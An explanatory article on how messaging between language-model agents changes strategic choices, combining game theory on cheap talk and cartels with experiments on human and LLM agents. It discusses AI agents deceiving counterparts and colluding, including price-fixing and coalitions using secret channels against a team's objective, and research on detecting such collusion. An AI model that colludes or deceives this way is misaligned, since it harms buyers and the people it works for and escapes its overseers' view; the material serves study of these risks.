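# Language and strategic choice among AI agents: how talk changes what they do, and whether it enables harmful coordination

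## What do strategy, communication, deception and collusion mean for AI agents?

Strategic communication among AI agents is the exchange of messages between AI systems whose results depend on one another's choices. These systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to the text they receive. The first widely used products built on them were chatbots, which answered a person's questions. Developers have since connected the models to tools and to each other, so a model can now negotiate a price, run a shop or divide a programming job with other models, mostly in ordinary language. Economists have long studied when talk helps people and firms work together, when it misleads them, and when it lets sellers fix prices. The same questions now arise for AI agents, and the terms for discussing them come largely from game theory.

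### Agents and their message channels

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps towards a goal, with tools, memory or messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how agents are usually built. A user states a goal in plain language, and the developer gives the model a web browser, a computer interface, a store of memories and the code that connects them ("scaffolding"). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls that code the harness, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model (the prompt), reads the reply, carries out any action the reply calls for, adds the outcome to the next prompt and repeats the process without a person having to steer it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the line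 between agents and other AI systems is not always clear, and tends to keep the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems.

Memory matters a good deal for strategy. A language model on its own retains nothing between calls, so an agent can use yesterday's prices only if the harness stores them and puts them back into the prompt. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) surveys memory designs ranging from raw, time-stamped logs to short summaries of past lessons. Because the harness supplies the memory, an experimenter can switch it on or off, which nobody can do with a human negotiator.

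A multi-agent system consists of two or more autonomous agents that interact. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), the agents may hold private information, share an objective or have separate ones, and adapt over time. Sometimes a single owner deploys all of them, for example when parts of a job must run at the same time or when one agent should be able to take over if another fails. In other systems, each agent works for a different owner, and the owners' interests may clash.

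A message channel is any means by which agents send text to each other. In a private chat, one agent writes to another and no one else reads the messages. In a broadcast, one agent writes to all the others. On a shared board, or "blackboard", every agent can post and read. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of how systems of AI agents communicate, cites MetaGPT, whose software-writing agents post status updates, pieces of code and fixes to a central repository. One system can have several channels at once. For example, *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that share a public channel while some members also have a secret one.

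The timing of messages also varies. Agents may take turns, each reading all earlier messages before it speaks, or they may all speak at once, in which case an agent may be answering a message that its sender has already replaced with a newer one. Agents from different companies can use common formats such as the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, in which an agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing what it can do so that other agents can find it and give it tasks.

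### Three games, and what the players want from talking

A game is a situation in which each player's result, called a payoff, depends on every player's choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. In the tables below, one player picks the row and the other picks the column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best known:

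| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated. When they talk, each player wants to persuade the other to cooperate, regardless of what it plans to do itself. A promise to cooperate is therefore as useful to a liar as to an honest player, so the listener has little reason to act on it.

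In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are two equilibria here, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Nobody has a reason to betray a partner who is certain to turn up for the stag, since 4 beats 3. The trouble is doubt. If the partner goes for the stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare yields 2 + *p*, so the stag is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. The players want reassurance from talking, and each has something to gain by giving it. (With these numbers even a hare hunter would rather see the other go after the stag, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. The reassurance is not beyond suspicion.)

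The third game is traditionally called Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other opera. Two agents face a similar problem when they must agree on one data format but each already uses its own.

| | Football | Opera |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Opera | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both meeting places are equilibria, but the players disagree about which is better. If they cannot talk, and each picks at random with the odds that leave the other indifferent between the two places, each chooses its own favourite three fifths of the time and the other's two fifths. They then meet only 48% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 a player gets from meeting at the other's favourite. Talking can help them avoid missed meetings. But each also wants to speak first, or more firmly, because saying "I'm already on my way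 to the stadium" settles the choice in the speaker's favour.

At one extreme, agents have identical preferences and therefore no conflict. Hammond and colleagues point out that one agent can then announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have no incentive to deviate. At the other extreme, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so they have nothing to cooperate on. Most real dealings fall in between, where it is a puzzle why talk should have any effect, since the messages are usually cheap talk, meaning they are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified.

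All this assumes that the players meet once. In a repeated game, they play the same game many times and see what happened before, so a choice in one round can be rewarded or punished in later ones. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, with probability *d* of another round after each one, and both players cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. Cooperating throughout brings each player an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). A player who defects from the start gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *d* is one half or more. The players can therefore sustain cooperation without exchanging messages, just by observing each other's choices.

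The threat of punishment no longer sustains cooperation when both players know which round is last. Neither player can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. What an experimenter tells the agents about the length of the game therefore affects whether they have a reason to cooperate.

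### Three model markets

Experiments on pricing mostly use one of three simple markets. The competitive price, which results when sellers do not coordinate, depends on the market model. Prices above it are called supracompetitive. For example, suppose two sellers offer the same good, which costs them 10 per unit, and buyers take *Q* units when the price is 130 − *Q*. If the sellers acted as one, they would charge 70, sell 60 units between them and earn 1,800 each.

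In the Bertrand model, sellers set prices and buyers buy from the cheaper seller. If both sellers charge 70, either can cut its price to 69, take every buyer and nearly double its profit, to 3,599. The other seller then undercuts it, and this continues until the price is close to the cost of 10. Experimenters often weaken this effect by making the two products slightly different, so that a small price gap does not move all the buyers. The competitive price is then somewhat above cost, and experimenters calculate it from the demand they assume.

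In the Cournot model, sellers choose quantities and the market sets the price. With the same buyers and costs, each seller produces 40 units in equilibrium, the price is 50 and each earns 1,600. If both cut output to 30 units, the price would rise to 70 and each would earn 1,800. If only one cuts output, it earns 1,500 while its rival earns 2,000. The choice between 30 and 40 units is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means limiting supply. A price of 45 would be far above the competitive level in the Bertrand market but below it in the Cournot market. A report that agents "charged high prices" therefore means little without the competitive price for that market.

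In a continuous double auction, many buyers and sellers can post offers at any moment, and a trade takes place whenever a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. Stock exchanges work roughly like this. The competitive price is where supply meets demand. If three buyers value one unit each at 9, 7 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 2, 4 and 6, then two units should change hands at a price between 5 and 6. If the sellers all agreed to ask 6.90, they would still find two buyers, but one seller would be left without a sale and would have a reason to ask a little less.

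### Deception

Deception means causing another party to believe something false, through what one says or withholds, in order to gain an advantage. It is possible when one side has information the other lacks. Hammond and colleagues use a standard example from economics, a used car whose seller knows its condition better than the buyer does. The seller can profit by calling a bad car good, making it look better than it is, or keeping quiet about its faults. Honest sellers suffer too, because a buyer who can't trust any seller may refuse a sound car.

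A false statement is not always deceptive. A language model may invent a wrong figure, an error researchers call hallucination, and gain nothing by it. An agent may promise to cooperate and then break the promise for reasons that arose later. A true statement can also deceive, as when a seller says "three people have already asked about this car" but omits that all three walked away after a test drive. With people, one would settle such cases by asking what the speaker intended. Whether software intends anything is disputed, so a practical substitute is to compare what the agent had in its prompt and memory, what it told the other party, and what it stood to gain.

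### Collusion

Cooperation is good in the Stag Hunt, but in the Cournot market, cooperation between sellers makes buyers pay 20 more per unit. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat collusion as a separate kind of failure in multi-agent systems, alongside miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together. In collusion, agents work together when they should not.

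Collusion is explicit when agents state an agreement in messages, and tacit when they coordinate without one by observing and responding to each other's actions, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma above. The two are harder to tell apart for AI agents than for company directors, and Hammond and colleagues expect that the distinction may break down. AI agents can communicate in forms very different from human ones. Their choices may also match because of a common cause. For example, two copies of the same model might both set a high price because they reason alike, without exchanging messages or observing each other. Either kind of collusion can also be unprompted, meaning that the agents were not instructed to collude.

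There is no universal definition of collusion, and two of those in use differ on whether it requires harm to an outsider. Hammond and colleagues report that in economics and law the word generally refers to "secretive cooperation" between two or more parties at someone else's expense. The party harmed is typically a customer. Nakamura and colleagues, who study teams working on a shared task, define collusion as a subset of the agents, a coalition, coordinating to steer the team towards outcomes that depart from the objective its designer set. They measure collusion by how far the result falls short of that objective.

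Suppose two rival shops each tell an agent to maximise that shop's profit, and the two agents privately agree to sell 30 units instead of 40. By the economists' usage this is collusion, because the deal is secret and harms the buyers. It is hard to call it collusion by the team definition, because nobody gave the agents a common objective and each did what its owner asked. The verdicts can reverse when agents act openly. Suppose two of six agents on a software project announce on the shared board that they will leave the dull tasks to the rest, and the project suffers. This is collusion by the team definition, because the two departed from the team's objective, but not by the economists' usage, because they did nothing in secret.

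Other definitions combine these elements. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires nearly all of them, defining collusion as agents secretly coordinating, breaking the designer's intended rules and benefiting at others' expense. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, split the common notion into secret agreement, intention and mutual benefit at others' expense, and kept only the last. They dropped secrecy because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. Formally, a group colludes relative to some baseline if every colluder does better than under the baseline and every victim does worse. The collusion is strong if the baseline and the collusive strategies are both equilibria. If the buyers count as players, the 30-unit deal would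 be weak collusion in a single round, but could be strong in a repeated market where the players expect enough future rounds.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that the harm-based definition still requires knowing what each agent counts as better or worse for itself, and it is not clear that language models have consistent preferences. They would let an outside party, such as the system's operator, decide which actions are harmful. They also require communication, which the harm-based definition leaves out, and would call behavior without it only coordination. Their definition of communication includes observing what other agents did earlier, so tacit collusion still counts as collusion. Two copies of a model whose actions match because of a common cause would not be colluding.

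Collusion is coordination among some agents that serves them and harms others or the purpose they were given. This definition covers both the shops and the software team, but it leaves open whether the agents' messages caused the coordination. Rose and colleagues at first included a causal test in their definition, which required that removing the relevant message would stop the harmful action. Checking this means rerunning the same episode without the message, which is often impossible outside a laboratory, and for the rest of their paper they settled for a correlation between the message and the action.

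## Why would talk that binds nobody change a strategic choice?

Cheap talk does not directly change the payoffs in a game, but it can change what a listener believes and therefore what the listener chooses, which does affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to conclude that a sensible listener should ignore such talk. A speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to tell the truth.

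Their opening example is a firm with two jobs to fill and an applicant who knows her own ability. If she is very able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one, which would bore her, is worth 0. If she is less able, the demanding job is worth 0 to her and the undemanding one is worth 1. The firm wants the same match as she does, so she tells it her true ability and it believes her. But if the demanding job is better paid and the firm can't easily monitor performance, a less able applicant also gets 2 from it. The applicant will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

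### Talking about facts

Most speakers fall somewhere between these two applicants and want to distort the truth a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what talk can convey in that case. In the standard example, a sender knows a number *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver doesn't know *t*, but hears a message from the sender and then picks an action *a*. The receiver wants the action to match *t* and loses (*a* − *t*)². The sender wants the action to be higher than *t* by an amount *b*, called the bias, and loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

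Exact, honest reporting is not stable here. If the receiver took every figure at face value, the sender would report *t* + *b*. If the receiver corrected for this by subtracting *b*, the sender would add 2*b*, and so on. But the sender can still convey some information by saying only which of a few intervals contains *t*. The receiver's best response is then to choose the action at the midpoint of that interval.

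How long must the intervals be? Take two neighbouring ones with lengths *L* and *M* that meet at *x*. The receiver acts at *x* − *L*/2 after one message and at *x* + *M*/2 after the other. A sender whose number is exactly *x* has to be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise some sender close to the boundary would gain by sending the wrong one. This sender's ideal action is *x* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

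*L*/2 + *b* = *M*/2 − *b*, and so *M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so messages become vaguer towards the top, the direction in which the sender wants to exaggerate.

With *b* = 0.1 and two messages, the lengths *L* and *L* + 0.4 must add up to 1, so *L* is 0.3. The sender says "low" when the number is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the receiver acts at 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at 0.2 would like an action of 0.3. It would welcome a small exaggeration, but the only one on offer would produce 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". A third message is impossible, since lengths of *L*, *L* + 0.4 and *L* + 0.8 add up to more than 1. (If *b* fell to 0.05, three would fit.)

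Once *b* reaches 1/4, even two messages are too many, because the longer interval would have to exceed 4*b*, which is at least 1. The receiver then learns nothing and chooses 0.5 whatever the sender says.

Crawford and Sobel showed that under standard assumptions every equilibrium has this interval form. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found and fixed mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

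Both sides benefit from the vague messages. With *b* = 0.1, the receiver's average loss falls from 0.083 when it has to guess to 0.031 when it hears "low" or "high", and the sender's falls from 0.093 to 0.041. The sender's loss would fall further, to 0.01, if it could bind itself to report the exact number. Without that commitment, the receiver can't rely on precise statements, because the sender is tempted to exaggerate.

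This is the most that talk can convey, and it may convey less. There is always another equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, says anything. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but think the outcome absurd between players who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. In the mathematics, words have no fixed meaning, so the job applicant could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low if the firm knew the code. People instead start with the usual meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a listener may disbelieve a message but won't treat it as meaningless.

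### Talking about intentions

Before a game, agents mostly talk about what they will do, and a speaker can still change its mind after speaking. Farrell and Rabin use two tests for such statements. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A message that passes both tests should be highly credible.

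In the Battle of the Sexes, "I'm going to the football" passes both tests. If the partner believes it, the partner will go to the football too, and then the speaker wants to be there. A speaker planning to go to the opera would not want the partner to believe it, because they would end up in different places and both get 0. So if only one of them speaks, both go to the event the speaker prefers, and the speaker gets 3 and the listener 2.

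If both speak at once, their announcements may each be credible but contradict each other. Suppose they follow their announcements when these match, and otherwise fall back on the random choices that earn each of them 1.2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each announces its own favourite about 69% of the time, the announcements match about 43% of the time, and each player earns about 1.75 on average. One round of talk recovers a good part, but not all, of what they lose by failing to coordinate. Further rounds help. Farrell and Rabin cite a proof by Rabin that, with enough rounds, every plausible equilibrium gives each player at least what it would get at the other's favourite, which is 2 here, since a player can always say "you choose".

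The Stag Hunt is harder, and theorists disagree about it. "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the partner believes it and hunts stag, the speaker does best to hunt stag too. But it isn't self-signaling, because a speaker who plans to hunt hare also gains if the partner hunts stag. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann concluded from this kind of payoff that players learn nothing from an agreement to hunt stag about what either will do, since each would make it whichever animal they planned to hunt.

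Farrell and Rabin find the argument forceful but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt. They don't explain why, but their account of self-commitment suggests that talk changes the speaker's incentives as well as the listener's beliefs. A player who plans to hunt hare but convinces its partner that it will hunt stag can now expect 4 from hunting stag, so it would do better to switch. The lie benefits only a player who can't change plans after speaking or who doubts that the message worked. The disagreement therefore depends on whether players decide before or after they talk.

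Experiments partly support both sides. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton had pairs play simple coordination games with and without messages beforehand. Without messages, play converged to the worse equilibrium, and messages moved it towards the better one. But agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred that their opponent make a particular choice, as Aumann had argued. If a hare were worth 2 whatever the partner did, a hare hunter would gain nothing from a false promise to hunt stag, so such a promise would be easier to believe.

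In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, "I'll cooperate" fails both tests. A liar gains as much from being believed as an honest player does, and a listener who believes the message still does better by defecting. According to the theory, talk should therefore not change what either player chooses.

### When a price agreement holds

Repetition changes the incentives, and for price agreements the required amount of patience is easy to work out. In the Bertrand market described earlier, sellers acting as one would charge 70 and earn 3,600 a round between them. Let *n* sellers all charge 70 and split this evenly, and let *d* again be the chance of another round (or, equivalently, the weight a seller gives to next round's profit compared with this round's). Each seller can expect a total of 3,600/(*n*(1 − *d*)) from keeping the agreement. A seller who charges slightly less takes almost the whole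 3,600 at once. If the others respond by selling at cost for good, it earns nothing afterwards. The agreement holds if

3,600/(*n*(1 − *d*)) ≥ 3,600, that is, *d* ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two sellers need a patience of at least 1/2, and five need at least 4/5, because each of the five gives up a larger one-time gain for a smaller share of the profit. The others can't punish a seller more harshly than by leaving it with zero profit, since it can always refuse to sell and earn zero. Charging a lower price doesn't make the agreement safer either, because the profit appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. A cartel that charges 20 needs as much patience as one that charges 70.

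The formula has no term for talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012) derive the same condition in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*. They point out that a court won't enforce a price-fixing agreement, so firms have the same incentive to keep one whether or not they have discussed it. But whether they have broken antitrust law depends on whether they talked. If this distinction is justified, talk must have some effect that the formula leaves out.

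Talk may help sellers choose one arrangement among many. If they are patient enough to sustain a price of 70, they can also sustain 20 or 45, and selling at cost is always an equilibrium too. Sellers who cannot talk have to find a common price by trial, and a seller loses its customers whenever it tries a higher price than the others. They also need a shared understanding of what will happen to a seller who undercuts. The message "Everyone charges 70, and if anyone goes lower we all go to cost" settles both the price and the punishment.

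Talk can also help sellers detect cheating when they can't see each other's prices. A seller whose sales fall does not know whether a rival gave secret discounts or demand fell. Fonseca and Normann cite work by Harrington and Skrzypacz on when sellers can sustain collusion by announcing their sales to each other, even though the announcements bind nobody and the true figures stay private. Sellers can lie about their sales, so the arrangement has to make honest reporting profitable.

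Theory suggests that talk may weaken a cartel if sellers can use it to renegotiate after one of them cheats. A price war hurts the sellers who wage it as well as the one they are punishing, so they all gain by forgiving the cheater and going back to the high price. But a seller who expects to be forgiven has no reason not to cheat in the first place.

Even an invitation to collude is suspect, because a seller who means to cheat would make it too. Farrell and Rabin consider a Cournot seller who says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." With the numbers used earlier, both sellers would produce 30 units instead of 40 and return to 40 for good after any breach. Neither seller gains by breaking this agreement if *d* is at least about 0.53, so the offer is self-committing for patient sellers. But if the rival believes a cheat's offer and produces 30, the cheat's best output is 45, which earns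 2,025 for one round instead of the usual 1,600. The punishment then only returns the cheat to 1,600 a round. Farrell and Rabin note that the offer would be self-signaling only if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never colluded. They do not conclude that such invitations are harmless, and they cite experiments that support the legal ban on competitors discussing prices.

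### What people do when they can talk

People cooperate far more in one-shot dilemmas after talking than the theory allows. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995), a meta-analysis of 35 years of experiments, found that communication raised cooperation significantly. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, a typical person who could talk would cooperate more than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which are the closer comparison for AI agents. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, and no significant difference between talk before a repeated dilemma and talk during it.

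Talk that binds nobody may change choices because it helps people judge how cooperative the other person is. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to separate this explanation from two others, that talk makes people feel closer and that it lets them make promises they would dislike breaking. Face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 74% of this increase to judging the other person. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, compares two different explanations, that talk strengthens people's sense of belonging to a group and that it triggers social norms, and argues for norms.

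Farrell and Rabin suggest that many people in these experiments behave as if they want to cooperate when the other player does, and not otherwise, so they aren't really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. If defecting against a cooperator brings 5 in money but feels bad enough to be worth only 2, then cooperating with a cooperator, at 3, is the better choice. Defecting against a defector still beats being the only cooperator. This makes the game a kind of Stag Hunt, and "I'll cooperate" becomes self-committing. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

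Whether this carries over to sellers, who face temptation again and again, is a question for the laboratory cartels. Fonseca and Normann had 168 students act as sellers of an identical good in groups of two, four, six or eight. In each round every seller named a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 buyers at no cost, and sellers who tied for lowest split the profit. Most groups first played without communication and then with one minute of typed group chat before each round. Each phase lasted at least 20 rounds, after which there was a 5/6 chance of another round each time. The average selling prices (leaving out the first five rounds) were:

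| Sellers | Patience needed | Price without chat | Price with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 of these markets once the chat opened. If the continuation chance of 5/6 (0.83) counts as patience, the formula's threshold predicts behavior poorly both with and without talk. Groups of four were patient enough to sustain a high price without talking, but they ended up close to cost. Groups of eight were not patient enough even with talk, yet they averaged 55.2. The threshold does correctly imply that larger groups find collusion harder. Talk made the most difference to groups of four, because pairs already did fairly well without it.

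The chat phase came second in these markets, so the students might have learned to collude through practice rather than through chat. Fonseca and Normann checked this with groups of four who never chatted, and whose prices averaged 2.84 in the first phase and 5.69 in the second. They also ran groups of four with the chat phase first. After the chat closed, those sellers still averaged 67.0, compared with 6.0 for sellers who had not yet talked. This difference narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.055), with six markets in each condition and a wide spread between them. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that closing a message channel may not undo an agreement already made in it.

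The transcripts suggest that sellers used the chat to agree on prices and to restore the agreement after someone undercut it. In 14 of the 24 markets, every seller charged 100 in the first round with chat, usually after one had proposed it and the rest had agreed. In five markets, the sellers instead took turns charging 99 while the others charged 100, and none of them ever broke the arrangement. Explicit threats were rare. When a seller undercut a common price of 100, the others often complained, heard an apology and tried again. Fonseca and Normann count 21 cases in which the price fell from 100 to 99, and in ten of them it was still at least 99 in the next round.

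Forgiveness did not always work. One group of eight sellers held the price at 100 for twelve rounds, until one charged 99, apologised and then undercut the others again. The others kept warning of a price war but returning to 100, and by the time two of them dropped to zero, several more had begun undercutting. The price averaged 38.4 over the remaining rounds. This looks like the problem theorists feared renegotiation would cause, though in most other markets talking after a breach seems to have helped.

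Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested that worry with a two-period game. In the first period, two players who both choose a high price get 60 each, and one who picks a medium price against a high one gets 114. In the second, both can choose high (120 each), medium (90 each) or low (30 each), and all three outcomes are equilibria. A player who colludes in both periods earns 180. One who cheats in the first period earns 144 in total if the low outcome follows, 204 if medium follows and 234 if high follows. Only the low outcome therefore deters cheating, and it reduces the punisher's second-period payoff as much as the cheat's.

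The 346 students played this game for up to 20 rounds, each time with a new partner, and the first ten rounds were silent. By the tenth round, 86% chose the low price in the first period and only 4% the high one. Cooper and Kühn then split them into five conditions. Students who still could not communicate kept moving towards the low price. In two other conditions, students could choose messages from a menu. Collusion rose at first and then collapsed, even where the menu let them say what they would do after a breach, because the punishments they threatened were too mild to make cheating unprofitable. With free chat before the first period, collusion dipped and then recovered, and 72% chose the high price in the final round.

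In the free chat, receiving an explicit threat to answer cheating with the low price cut the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points, which is good evidence that talk helps people agree on the punishment as well as the price. Receiving a promise to be trustworthy had no significant effect. People who sent such a promise were 19 points less likely to cheat, but Cooper and Kühn caution that the promise may not be the cause, since someone may choose a message and an action together. Talk about intentions may also matter more than exchanging facts. *Communication And Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) found that verifiable ("hard") information raised prices only slightly in laboratory markets, while unverifiable ("soft") information raised them substantially.

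In the last of Cooper and Kühn's conditions, students could also chat between the two periods. Theory predicted that this would eliminate collusion, since a cheated player would gain by forgiving. Instead, collusion was higher and steadier than in any other condition. Cheated students did forgive more often, with 65% still choosing the high price in the second period, compared with 45% when there was no second chat. But 57% of the conversations after a breach contained a rebuke, and 48% contained an apology. Cooper and Kühn suggest that the rebuke punished cheats without requiring anyone to give up money. In both chat conditions, cheating on an agreement still paid more on average than keeping it, but most students kept their agreements.

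## Do language models choose differently when they can talk to each other?

Agents built on language models often choose differently when they can exchange messages, though they sometimes cooperate less. The evidence comes from experiments that run the same game with and without a message channel. Cheap talk theory predicts that messages help most when players mainly need reassurance about what the others will do or a way to settle on the same option, and that they change nothing in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

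### Coordination games

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four agents play a Stag Hunt for three rounds. Each group consisted of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing and each hare hunter got 3. In one condition the agents chose in silence, and in the other each first broadcast a single word to the group. Agents hunted stag 96.7% of the time when they could send a word, and never when they were silent. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds, and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

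Theory predicts roughly this. Suppose an agent thinks that each of the others will independently hunt stag with probability *p*. Its expected payoff from hunting stag is 10*p*³, which exceeds the certain 3 from hunting hare only if *p* is above about 0.67. Without communication, it has little reason to be that confident. Aumann's objection to promises in the Stag Hunt doesn't apply here, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. The others therefore have good reason to believe an agent that says "stag".

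The size of the effect is less certain. The abstract of the conference version, published under the same title (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2026), gives the rise as 0% to 48.3%, rather than to 96.7%. The difference matters because stag hunters get nothing if anyone in their group hunts hare. At 96.7% nearly every hunt succeeds, but at 48.3% about half the choices are still hare.

In the 2025 version, groups of two pairs of related models hunted stag 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with the one-word channel. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family behave alike because their developers trained them in similar ways. If so, some of what looks like coordination comes from similar training and needs no messages.

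Talk had the opposite effect in several versions of the Battle of the Sexes. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, ran 1,420 games of one or ten rounds between two agents using the same model, either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Each agent scored 10 for meeting at its own favourite, 7 for meeting at the other's and nothing if they missed each other. In half the experiments, each agent sent one message before every choice. Without messages, GPT-4o pairs at first missed each other almost every time, then reached moderate agreement over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and did worse overall. Llama pairs improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them.

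This contradicts the theory that even one simultaneous exchange of announcements should help players who would otherwise have to guess. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that messages may add noise, and their results vary widely between runs. The agents may also have been too polite. If each offers to go to the other's favourite, they miss each other, just as they would if both insisted on their own. "Appreciate" was one of the five most frequent distinctive words in the English messages, but this is weak evidence. In the longer games, the silent pairs also had a substitute for talk, since each agent could see where the other had gone and adjust.

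### Social dilemmas

Talking usually makes people cooperate more, but it only sometimes has that effect on language models. Buscemi and colleagues ran 4,320 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma and concluded that communication fosters cooperation in that game, but their detailed results are mixed. Llama pairs cooperated more with messages in Arabic and in most of the English versions, but less in Vietnamese. GPT-4o pairs generally cooperated slightly less with messages in all three languages. Messages helped most clearly in the ten-round games, where Llama agents without them tended to defect more after the first round, while those that could exchange messages kept up their cooperation.

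Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found a more consistent rise. They ran 19,200 ten-round games with four small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). In the games with talk, each agent wrote one sentence before every choice, without seeing the other's. Average cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 58.6% without talk to 82.1% with it. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be, so theory allows cooperation even without talk. Messages may help players settle on it.

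However, cooperation rose almost as much in a game that leaves nothing to discuss. In Harmony, an agent earns more by cooperating whatever its partner does, so messages about intentions should be useless. Cooperation still rose from 70.5% to 89.9%. The results for each model suggest why:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, silent | Prisoner's Dilemma, with talk | Harmony, silent | Harmony, with talk |
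|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 94.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48.3% | 75.6% | 53.2% | 85.0% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 79.8% | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.8% | 82.3% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

Silent Qwen and Granite agents mostly alternated between the two choices, whatever the game. Across all the games, 91.5% of silent Qwen agents switched in every round. Lorè and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a tendency not to repeat the previous answer. An agent that alternates cooperates half the time, and messages largely ended the alternation, so much of these two models' rise in cooperation may have little to do with trust. The results for Falcon and Gemma are more informative. Talk barely changed their choices in Harmony, where Gemma's cooperation had little room to rise, but it raised their cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 9 to 11 percentage points.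 This modest effect resembles the one seen in humans.

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version used in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each of five agents gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it puts in. All five agents used the same model, and each of six models played five 20-round games per condition. On average, agents put in at least one token 59% of the time when silent, and 92% when they could post messages to the whole group. Grok 3 rose from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen Plus reached only 62% even when it could write both publicly and privately. These percentages don't capture increases in how much agents gave. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, doubled its average contribution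 from 10 tokens to 20.

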